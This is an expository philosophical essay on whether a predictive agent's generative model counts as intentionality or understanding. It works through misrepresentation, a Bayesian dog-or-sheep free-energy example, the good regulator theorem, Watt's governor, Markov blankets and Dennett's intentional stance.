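# Can a Predictive Agent's Generative Model Count as Understanding or Intentionality?

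## What intentionality, understanding and a generative model are

A predictive agent is a system that perceives and acts by predicting its own sensory inputs from an inner model of what causes them. Many neuroscientists think that the brain works this way, and engineers build robots and AI programs on related principles. Some philosophers hold that such a model is about the world, much as a belief or a map is, and some would count a good enough model as understanding. Sceptics reply that "model" and "belief" are an observer's way of describing the system and don't refer to anything inside it. Philosophers were already discussing the underlying puzzle of how one thing can be about another in the 1870s.

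### Aboutness, vehicle and content

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought about Paris, a fear of spiders and a road map all have it. The word misleads English speakers, because an intention to act is only one of many mental states that are about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to the picture of a mind aiming at its objects as an archer aims at a target.

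Franz Brentano, an Austrian philosopher and psychologist, brought intentionality into modern debate in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wrote that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object". Someone who loves must love something, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something. Brentano also held that nothing physical has this feature. If he is right, neither a computer nor a brain described in purely physical terms has intentionality. Much of the later work on the subject tries to show how a physical thing could have it.

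The task is hard because aboutness differs from ordinary relations. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. The object also doesn't have to be near or present. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, lists thoughts about an apple out of sight in a rucksack, a mountain in Tibet and the future explosion of the sun. What ties such a thought to its object cannot simply be that the object is now acting on the thinker.

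Cognitive scientists usually approach the problem by supposing that the mind contains representations, which are states that stand for things and can be accurate or inaccurate about them. Each representation has a vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents about the world. In the printed sentence "roses are red", the vehicle is ink, which may be black, and the content concerns flowers and their colour. In a brain the vehicle might be a pattern of activity across neurons, and in a computer a set of voltages. Ink gets its meaning from readers, but a theory of the mind needs at least some states whose content doesn't depend on a reader. Searle's Chinese room argument relies on this difference.

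Machine-learning engineers use the word "representation" more loosely. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers apply it to any internal encoding of data that a model can use, and that they can build excellent systems without asking what fixes a representation's content. So an engineer who says that a network "represents" dogs has not yet taken a side in the philosophical dispute.

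### The test of error

On most theories, a representation differs from a mere correlation because it can be wrong. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) illustrates this with a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall in ordinary light causes some state R in a viewer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red bulb. On the toy theory, R then means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", and it is true in both cases. But the viewer in front of the white wall has mistaken it for a red one. Each new way of fooling the viewer adds another alternative to R's meaning, so R is never false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

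Replacing causes with statistical information does not help. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare a person with normal sight and a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for an object that is on the right, and the natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents the object's location. But flipping an image destroys no information, so the wearer's visual states depend on the scene as closely as the other person's do. A measure of information therefore gives both the same score and does not explain the mistake. Objects that do not exist pose an even harder problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about working out what the internal states of neural networks mean, gives the example of Santa Claus. People think about him even though no brain state shares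 information with him.

Error is another reason to use representation in explaining behaviour. People say that a walker stumbled because she misperceived the ground, or that a man missed his train because he thought it was not yet eight. In Shea's neural example, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and if they fire for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. This is puzzling because the cells act on one another in the same way whether they are right or wrong, and their accuracy depends on something outside the rat's head, namely where it is standing.

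An observer can misread a state without the state itself misrepresenting anything. A tree that lived through severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years, so a forester who counts them will get its age wrong. As Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads the rings, so the error is the forester's. Many theorists conclude that a state represents something only if the system that contains the state also uses it. They disagree about what determines whether the representation is correct. Some say it is the function that evolution or learning gave the state, and others say it is how the state's parts correspond to the parts of its target.

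### Understanding, provisionally

A pupil who only repeats what they are taught can have true beliefs about a subject without understanding it. As a working definition, to understand something is to grasp how it and its parts depend on one another and on other things, well enough to explain it and answer what-if questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. It also describes a case from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which someone accepts, on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. The belief may be true, and it includes a reason, but the person may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion, in which case they represent the reason without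 understanding it.

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, gives a more precise definition, on which a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it belongs to. Causation is the best-known such relation, though there may be others, and a good model also represents which things do *not* depend on each other. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. A physicist, for example, understands the jittering of pollen grains in water better than a graduate student, who understands it better than a freshman. Dellsén departs from the working definition by allowing understanding without an explanation. Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, doubt that understanding requires any special ability beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge.

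Whether a predictive agent understands anything depends largely on what "grasp" means. Dellsén uses the word as shorthand for whatever relation holds between a mind and its models, and leaves the details open. If grasping a model means only having and using it, an agent with the right inner model already understands something. Anyone who thinks grasping involves more than this has to say what else it requires.

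Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that understanding requires more than tracking states. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which dominoes that pop back up after falling form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641 by setting off a row of 641 dominoes, a certain domino further on never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by saying that the domino's neighbours never fell, and that their neighbours didn't either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the states the model tracks, but Gupta and Pruthi object that the concept of a world model could then fit anything and would explain less.

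A system could meet one half of the working definition and fail the other, as the domino example shows. A domino-by-domino simulation can answer what-if questions. Given 642, it will show a signal running down the stretch that means "divisor found". But it lacks the short reason that covers both runs. They also say that someone who pictures electrons jumping between orbits does not understand Niels Bohr's theory of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain the sharp lines in the spectra of elements. That may be so, but this case is weaker evidence because it concerns understanding a theory, which Dellsén distinguishes from understanding the thing the theory describes. For example, a historian can understand the phlogiston theory completely and learn little about heat from it.

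A system's skill in using a representation also doesn't show whether it can build a new one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes they haven't been asked about before. Both then receive reports of which of the fifteen possible passages between six places exist in a new environment. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. No quiz about the original map could have told them apart. Anyone who says a system understands a domain needs to say whether that includes the ability to learn a new one.

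### Inner models, from Helmholtz to AI

The idea that minds work by using predictive models is older than the computer. Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, described perception as unconscious inference in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1856–1867, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*). Many different scenes can cast the same pattern of light on the eye, and the perceiver infers, without noticing any reasoning, the objects that would ordinarily produce it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that does not resemble the sea but predicts the water level by combining oscillations as the tides do. An organism with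 a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arose. Craik added that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from its target.

Predictive processing is a current theory that builds on both men's ideas. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* (Williams, 2017) summarises it as the view that brains organise themselves around reducing the mismatch between the sensory inputs they predict and the inputs they receive. Active inference adds that an agent can also reduce the mismatch by acting to make its predictions come true.

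In AI, the corresponding term is "world model", a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. A model-based agent uses such a predictor before it acts, much as Craik's organism tries out alternatives in its head. A model-free agent learns which actions bring reward in which situations, without predicting what the environment will do next. Gupta and Pruthi reserve "world model" for internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, while other researchers apply it to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora because their output looks physically plausible. Most model-based agents choose actions for the reward they expect, whereas in active inference the goals themselves take the form of predictions.

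### A worked example: dog or sheep

A generative model is a joint probability distribution, p(e,h), over observations e (for "evidence") and hidden causes h. It assigns a probability to every pairing of a cause with an observation. It is usually split into two factors, a prior p(h), which is the probability of each cause before any evidence, and a likelihood p(e|h), which is the probability of the evidence given each cause. The model is called generative because it can produce data, by drawing a cause from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood. Inference, or model inversion, works back from an observation to its probable causes.

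Suppose an agent sees a dim shape in a field where three-quarters of the animals are dogs and the rest are sheep. A dog would look like this with probability 0.2, and a sheep with probability 0.4.

| | Dog | Sheep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Likelihood of this shape | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Joint probability (prior × likelihood) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Posterior (joint ÷ 0.25) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
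| The agent's guess, q | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two joint probabilities add up to p(e), the probability of seeing such a shape, which is 0.25. Dividing each by this total gives the posterior p(h|e), the exact Bayesian answer: 0.6 for a dog and 0.4 for a sheep. A sheep is twice as likely as a dog to produce this shape, but dogs are common enough here that the animal is still more likely to be a dog.

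With two animals the sum is trivial. With thousands of interacting causes the total p(e) has far too many terms to add up, and without it there is no exact posterior. The system must make do with an approximate answer q(h), the recognition distribution. The agent in the table has settled on q = (0.8, 0.2), which is too confident of a dog. Variational free energy measures how good such an answer is without using the posterior at all:

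F = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(e,h)]

F = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.15) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.10) = 1.339 + 0.139 = 1.478 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Everything in the calculation is available to the agent, since it needs only q and the generative model. Now, p(e,h) equals p(h|e) times p(e), and putting that product into the formula splits the free energy into two parts:

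F = KL(q || p(h|e)) − ln p(e)

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the exact posterior. Here it is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.2301 − 0.1386, or about 0.092 nats. The second part, −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, is the surprise, which is larger when the evidence is less probable under the model. The two parts sum to 1.478 nats.

The split shows why an agent benefits from lowering free energy. The surprise does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative. So any change of q that lowers F must lower the divergence by the same amount, and F reaches its minimum of 1.386 exactly when q equals (0.6, 0.4). By lowering F, an agent can therefore approach the exact answer without ever computing it. That answer can still be wrong, because it favours a dog even if the animal is a sheep. Whether the 0.092 nats measure any *mis*representation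 is a question for the case of the brain that takes a sheep for a dog.

Predictive coding is one algorithm for adjusting q. The system predicts its input from its current guess, then uses the prediction error, the difference between the actual input and the prediction, to revise the guess. It repeats this until the error stops falling. At that point it has inverted its model by working back from the input to a cause, as in Facchin's example of getting from an orange image on the retina to a carrot (*Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*). If the system confidently guesses that the shape in the field is a dog, it predicts a sharper muzzle than the shape shows, and the mismatch moves its guess towards "sheep". If the model assumes bell-curve noise and the system keeps only a single best guess, free energy is, apart from constants, a sum of squared errors, including departures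 from the prior, each weighted by the reliability of the signal. Reducing the errors then lowers the free energy directly.

An agent can change the 1.386 nats of surprise by acting, which changes the evidence, but not by revising its guess. If it walks closer, it may replace a dim shape with a clear view that its model makes more probable. As Facchin describes predictive processing, the brain produces movement by predicting the bodily sensations of a movement that has not yet happened. The prediction doesn't match the limb's present position, and spinal reflexes remove the mismatch by moving the limb. Older theories of motor control needed one model to turn goals into commands and another to forecast the effects of those commands, while predictive processing keeps only the forecasting model. Over longer periods a system can also learn, which means changing p(e,h) itself so that the evidence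 it usually meets becomes less surprising.

### Three separate questions

The figures 0.6 and 0.4 belong to two values of a variable, which whoever wrote the example labelled "dog" and "sheep". Nothing in the arithmetic itself is about animals. Before concluding from this arithmetic that a system has a mind, one has to settle three things that are easy to confuse.

**Does the system have a model?** An observer can often write down a distribution p(e,h) such that a system behaves as if it were lowering free energy. This does not show that anything in the system stores or computes those probabilities, just as predicting a planet's orbit with equations does not show that the planet contains those equations.

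**Is the model about the world?** Suppose that something inside does carry the numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets out a sceptic's argument that applies to any predictive system. A system that learns to predict data from a complex process will develop inner variables that correlate with the variables of that process, because efficient compression requires it. Correlation is therefore expected in any such system, and the test of error shows that it isn't enough to make the model about the world. Evidence that the system uses those variables counts for more. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann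 and Queloz infer that the feature helps cause the output and doesn't merely correlate with the bridge.

Even a model that a system uses may not represent anything. Facchin examines a simple robotic "brain" that predicts its inputs and acts on its predictions, grants that it has a generative model, and argues that no part of it qualifies as a representational vehicle. On that view, the model is practical know-how about how movements change sensations. Martínez separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what fixes its particular content. Shea thinks a theory has to answer both at once.

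**Is having the model understanding?** The joint distribution alone does not determine what depends on what. The probability of 0.15 for a dog together with this shape equals 0.75 × 0.2, starting from the animal, and also 0.25 × 0.6, starting from the shape. Only the first calculation follows the direction of cause and effect. Throwing a blanket over a sheep changes the shape but not the animal, and a table of joint probabilities does not imply this. A system with only the table could predict flawlessly as long as nobody interfered, but it would have no basis for predicting the effects of interference. A model that also records the direction of dependence comes much closer to what Dellsén requires for understanding. However, Dellsén counts a structure as a model only under an interpretation that links its parts to parts of the phenomenon, so on his account a system whose inner states are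 about nothing cannot use them to understand anything.

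## A doorstop and a steam-engine governor: models that an observer attributes

Whether a predictive agent has a model at all may seem the easiest of the three questions. Some definitions make it too easy, because even a doorstop meets them. Under such a definition, learning that a brain has a model tells us almost nothing. These definitions are still worth working through, because their failures show what would make the claim informative.

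### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove this idea, which had previously only been suggested. They hoped to give brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain regulates its body and surroundings to keep its owner alive.

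In their setup, a system takes one of several states with fixed probabilities, and a regulator responds to each state, perhaps partly at random. The state and the response together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, the regulator consists of variables in the hunter's brain, and the good outcome is a hit. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

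H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The proof starts from the assumption that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, would lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its response to a state only when this doesn't change the outcome, so a single fixed response would do as well. Choosing one response for each state gives a function h from the system's states to the regulator's responses. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

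Conant and Ashby prove less than their title claims. Suppose either of the hunter's two barrels would bring down the bird, and the hunter tosses a coin to choose between them. The hunter is an optimal regulator, but the choice of barrel is not a function of what the bird does. They allow for such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex". A worse problem is that h can be constant. If one response produces the same outcome in every state of the system, a regulator that always makes that response is as simple and as successful as any, and by this definition it is a model of the system.

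Even when h is not constant, it is only a rule for responding, and a regulator can follow it without storing or inferring anything. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher John Wentworth as saying that the claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because a heating system that holds a house at exactly 2 °C all winter succeeds by achieving zero entropy. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* complains that the argument starts with regulators that ensure good states and then replaces goodness with entropy.

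### A version that covers every good regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. Conant and Ashby's kind of model behaves like a simplified copy of its target, whereas Virgo and colleagues say a system has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its states so that the beliefs change as a correct reasoner's would. They treat time as a series of steps and leave chance out.

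The agent is a machine with a set of internal states. Each state x determines an action a(x), and x together with a sensor reading s determines the next state, u(x,s). The environment is a machine too. Its current state y and the agent's action determine both its next state y′ and the reading s that the agent receives. When the two machines are coupled, each pair of states has exactly one successor:

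(x, y) → (u(x,s), y′)

An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C, and for an animal, every pair in which its body temperature is healthy. A pair in G may eventually lead to one outside it, so the observer looks for a regulating set K. This is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, which means that the successor of every pair in K is also in K. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator, because when it starts from a pair in K, all later pairs are in G.

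The beliefs come from K. The belief map ψ, which is one kind of interpretation map, takes each agent state to the environment states that accompany it in K:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). If ψ(x) contains a single state, the agent counts as certain, and if it contains every state, the agent counts as knowing nothing. Unlike the beliefs about the dog and the sheep, these beliefs have no probabilities and only separate what is possible from what is not.

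An observer can't assign beliefs just anyhow. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is in some set of states B, takes action a and receives reading s. For each state in B, this person can work out what would have happened, and can discard the states that would have produced a different reading. The states to which the remaining ones lead form the set update(B, a, s). A belief map is consistent if, for every x and s,

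update(ψ(x), a(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x,s))

So the agent's next belief must leave open every possibility that the careful reasoner would. It may leave open more, because Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget.

The main step of the proof is that K is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. If the agent in state x "believes" y is possible, then (x, y) is in K by definition. Forward closure means the successor pair is also in K, so y′ belongs to ψ(u(x,s)), as consistency requires. The converse follows by reversing the argument. The observer then attributes goals in the same way, by collecting the environment states that accompany each x in G. Since K lies inside G, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, whether it regulates a room or its own body.

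Conant and Ashby needed to set aside the unnecessarily complex regulators, whereas this theorem has no exceptions. That ought to make one suspicious.

### A clock that is always right

Suppose an environment alternates between two states, L and R, and an agent alternates between l and r. The agent has no sensor, and its actions change nothing. An observer counts it as success when the letters match. There are four pairs, and they form two cycles:

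(l, L) → (r, R) → (l, L)

(l, R) → (r, L) → (l, R)

The two pairs in the upper cycle make a regulating set, which gives ψ(l) = {L} and ψ(r) = {R}. These attributed beliefs are consistent. When the agent is in l, its attributed belief is {L}, and someone who knows that the environment is at L can infer that it will be at R next. The agent then moves to r, where its attributed belief is {R}. The same check works from r. On this interpretation, the agent is certain and correct about where the environment is at every step.

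But the agent is a free-running clock, and it matches the environment only because someone set it correctly. If anything holds the environment up for a single step, the pair drops into the lower cycle. The clock is then wrong at every step, and nothing in it can register the mistake. Nor does anything in the clock favour the matching interpretation. An observer who has no preference among the four pairs can choose any of three regulating sets:

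| Regulating set | Belief in state l | Belief in state r |
|---|---|---|
| (l, L) and (r, R) | {L} | {R} |
| (l, R) and (r, L) | {R} | {L} |
| All four pairs | {L, R} | {L, R} |

An observer can therefore describe the same mechanism as always certain of one thing, always certain of the opposite, or always ignorant. It is hard to see what could make one of these descriptions the true account of what it believes.

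If we add a sensor that reports the state to which the environment has just moved, and the agent copies the report, every mismatch disappears after one step. From (l, R), for example, the environment moves to L, the sensor reports L, and the agent is in l, so the letters match again. The set in the second row is no longer forward-closed, and the interpretation on which l means R fails.

But it fails only if the observer uses the actual environment as the agent's model. Virgo and colleagues also permit models of other environments, since an agent may be wrong about its surroundings. An observer could attribute a model in which the sensor always indicates the opposite side, and then l would again mean R.

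The consistency condition also does not constrain how an agent responds to a surprise. An agent that believes {L} should expect the environment to move to R. If its sensor reads L instead, the careful reasoner has no possibilities left, so the update is the empty set. The empty set is contained in every set, so the condition is satisfied whatever the agent "believes" next, whether it corrects itself or carries on regardless. This is a serious omission if the ability to be wrong separates a representation from a mere correlation.

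### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues themselves give the example of a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. The belief an observer attributes to it is therefore always the whole of K. This belief is consistent because anyone who knows that the environment is in K can infer that it will still be in K at the next step.

This unchanging belief can be arbitrarily detailed. Suppose that a strong enough gust would push the doorstop aside. K then excludes every weather state that would lead to such a gust, so the observer attributes a correct forecast to the doorstop. All the detail in the forecast comes from the environment and the observer's analysis of it. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial because the beliefs do not depend in any interesting way on the agent's state. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who interviews witnesses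 and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would depend on what the detective has found out. They explain the difference by how closely a system is "intertwined" with its environment, a notion they leave informal.

A formal version would need some care because of cases like the clock. The belief attributed to the clock changes at every step, so it is not trivial in the way the doorstop's is, but the clock does not respond to evidence either. The detective differs from both in that the detective's beliefs change *because* of the clues, and would have changed differently if the clues had been different.

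Trivial models also undercut the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, to start designing any regulator by building a model, because a designer can ignore that requirement if a wedge of rubber satisfies it.

To apply the 2025 theorem, an observer must first decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set describes how it succeeds. Virgo and colleagues say none of these seem to be inherent properties of a system. They suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible choice at once or by scoring some choices as better than others. One might also look to biology, where an organism's need to stay alive could favour one goal over the rest.

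### Watt's governor

James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor from windmills to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 as a model of cognition without representation. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, represent it as a number, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, with no such number and no sequence of steps. Van Gelder proposed that minds might work more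 like Watt's governor than like a computer, though he did not think that the governor has a mind. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) summarises the proposal as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems".

An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, and Bechtel defends it against van Gelder's arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder had pointed out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they don't need the word. The speed of a flywheel can't work a valve directly, so Watt added arms that put the speed into a form the linkage could use. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but adds that the valve uses this correlation.

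Van Gelder then denied that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel regarded the lag as only a brief misrepresentation. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel saw no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help to change it.

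Bechtel is more convincing on most of this exchange, though his point about lag needs more support. While the engine accelerates, one could say either that the arms misrepresent its present speed or that they correctly represent its speed a moment ago. Calling the lag an error requires knowing what the arms are *supposed* to indicate, and Bechtel's answer relies on what Watt designed them to do. That is less arbitrary than an observer's free choice of a good set, but it still comes from outside the machine.

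### The governor as a predictive agent

Van Gelder's example of a system without representations turns out to fit the mathematics of active inference. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote down a generative model for the governor in two equations. With θ for the angle of the arms, they are:

θ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + w

Here θ is what the governor "observes", and x is a hidden state of the engine that is supposed to produce the observation. The hidden state drifts back towards a set angle θ₀ at a rate given by α, and z and w are noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, free energy is again a sum of squared prediction errors. The governor can lower it by revising its estimate of x ("perception") or by changing the angle ("action").

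Baltieri and colleagues then make α very large. The estimate of x settles at θ₀ almost at once and stays there, which leaves only action. Its rate of change is

−(effect of action on angle) × (precision of the senses) × (θ − θ₀)

The precision is the reliability that the model assigns to the observation. Baltieri and colleagues set it equal to k/I, where k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes of speed. They set the effect of action on the angle to sin θ₀. The expression becomes

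−sin(θ₀) × (k/I) × (θ − θ₀)

which is the textbook formula for the flywheel's acceleration near its steady speed. An engineer who trusted the description could say that the governor infers the state of its engine and acts to make its predictions come true.

The modelling choices behind the result show how little it means. Because the precision is k/I, a heavier flywheel counts as a less reliable sensor. The estimate of the hidden state, which should be central to a predictive agent, stays at θ₀ and drops out of the final equation. Baltieri and colleagues note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake". The noise terms express the modeller's uncertainty, and a large α is the modeller's assumption.

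The governor thus fits equations that it does not contain, as a planet does, and a brain's fit with active inference cannot by itself establish that the brain contains a generative model. Baltieri and colleagues go further and call it misleading in general to treat generative models as internal models that a system uses. The governor gives less support for that broader claim. A ship's autopilot, for example, can store an estimate of the ship's position and a figure for the estimate's reliability. If an engineer finds the estimate in the computer's memory and changes it while the sensor readings stay the same, the ship will turn. Similar equations describe both devices, but only the autopilot has a separate part that corresponds to the estimate. Determining whether a system contains a generative model therefore requires examining its internal parts in each case.

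### Anything with a Markov blanket

Karl Friston, the British neuroscientist who developed active inference, proposed the free energy principle, which extends the claim from governors to almost everything that lasts. The principle relies on a statistical idea called a Markov blanket. A set of variables forms a Markov blanket around a system if, once the blanket's state is known, the variables outside give no further information about those inside. For example, if heat enters a house only through its walls, then someone who knows the temperature of the walls' inner surfaces learns nothing more about the air indoors from the weather.

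In outline, the argument starts with a system that keeps its blanket and settles into a steady pattern of behaviour. Each blanket state goes with a typical internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Pairing these gives each typical internal state a distribution over external states, which one can call its belief. As the internal state moves towards the one typical for the current blanket state, it behaves as if it were lowering free energy. Virgo and colleagues note that this pairing resembles their belief map, though they don't know exactly how the two theories are related.

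*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) says that work on the free energy principle usually looks for a single privileged belief state, which relates to the system's actual or typical environment. This avoids having to choose between the three interpretations of the clock. But *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) points out that if an observer derives a system's model from the way the environment really behaves, the model can't differ from the environment. The system could misjudge its present situation, but it could never be mistaken about how its world works, as people often are.

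The best-known objection to the principle concerns the Markov blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for analysing a set of variables that a modeller has chosen. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues object that researchers use the tool and then draw conclusions about the boundary. Adding or removing variables may change the blanket a modeller gets, but it doesn't move the edge of a cell.

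Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but argue that the two kinds of blanket are ends of a continuum. A scientist can start with a blanket as only a tool and then add detail to the model, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own boundary. Each addition commits the scientist to a more specific claim about real mechanisms. Bruineberg and colleagues had wondered whether the blanket would still contribute anything after so many additions. Seth and colleagues answer that it would, because it helps to specify the parts of the model that concern boundaries.

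The reply describes scientific practice well, but it makes the case for realism about a model depend on evidence about how the cell makes its membrane. Without such evidence, a Markov blanket gives no more reason to credit a system with beliefs than the doorstop's regulating set does.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs could depend on an observer's stance and still be real. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up, and one who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. People take this stance when they play against a chess program and expect it to defend its queen, without knowing what its circuits are doing.

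In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that such descriptions are more than convenient fictions. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. Observers can ignore a pattern, and two observers may pick out different ones, but whether a given description is shorter than the full list doesn't depend on the observer.

Recent mathematical versions of the intentional stance drop Dennett's requirement that the stance improve prediction. Biehl and Virgo ask instead whether it is consistent. Their test assigns each internal state of a machine a probability distribution, which represents the machine's beliefs. These beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and the machine's actions must be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. The conditions apply only to the machine, so its beliefs may be consistent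 and still badly wrong about its surroundings.

McGregor and colleagues consider outward behaviour alone, and find that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs. If a system always behaves the same way in the same circumstances, there is a goal and an imagined environment for which its behaviour is the *only* best one. In that environment, the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. A stone on a beach then acts perfectly on the belief that moving by itself would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because one might have expected agents to behave in some special way that a test could detect. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say that their work calls into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents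 in this way. Dennett's theory excluded stones by treating some attributions as better than others, but McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say which are better.

Dennett's own test does better on the simple cases, provided that it justifies attributing beliefs only when this works better than the best description without them. For an artefact, that description usually comes from the design stance. "It wants the engine to run at a steady speed" is much shorter than a description of every molecule, so by that comparison the governor looks like a believer. But "the arms rise with the speed and close the valve" is just as short and predicts more. The same is true of "it alternates" for the clock and "it stays put" for the doorstop. Biehl and Virgo set the design stance aside in their summary of Dennett. If we include it, we don't need to attribute beliefs to any of the three devices,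 but we plausibly do to a good chess program, since even its programmers can't follow its calculations fast enough to predict a move.

The resulting line is not arbitrary, but it is blurred, because the intentional stance makes prediction easier by degrees, and how much it helps depends on what the predictor can calculate. A being that could compute the motion of every particle would not need the stance to predict human beings. Dennett answered that such a being would still miss a real pattern. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know whether anything inside the system corresponds to that pattern.

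### Being a model and having one

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's distinction between being a model and having one is more useful for that purpose. Seth and colleagues describe the governor as *being* a model of its environment from an external observer's perspective. A nervous system that implements a generative model and uses it to reduce prediction error is better described as *having* one. Conant and Ashby's regulators are models without having them. Virgo and colleagues speak of "having" a model but acknowledge that, in Seth's sense, their agents might only be models, because an observer attributes the beliefs to them.

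To apply the distinction, Seth and colleagues propose that scientists may say a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. If the governor had a model of the engine, one might expect it to keep an estimate of the engine's speed when the signal is interrupted. But if the spindle comes loose from the flywheel, the spindle stops, the arms fall, and the valve opens wide, however fast the engine is running. The free-running clock has the opposite defect, since it keeps going without a signal but no signal could correct it.

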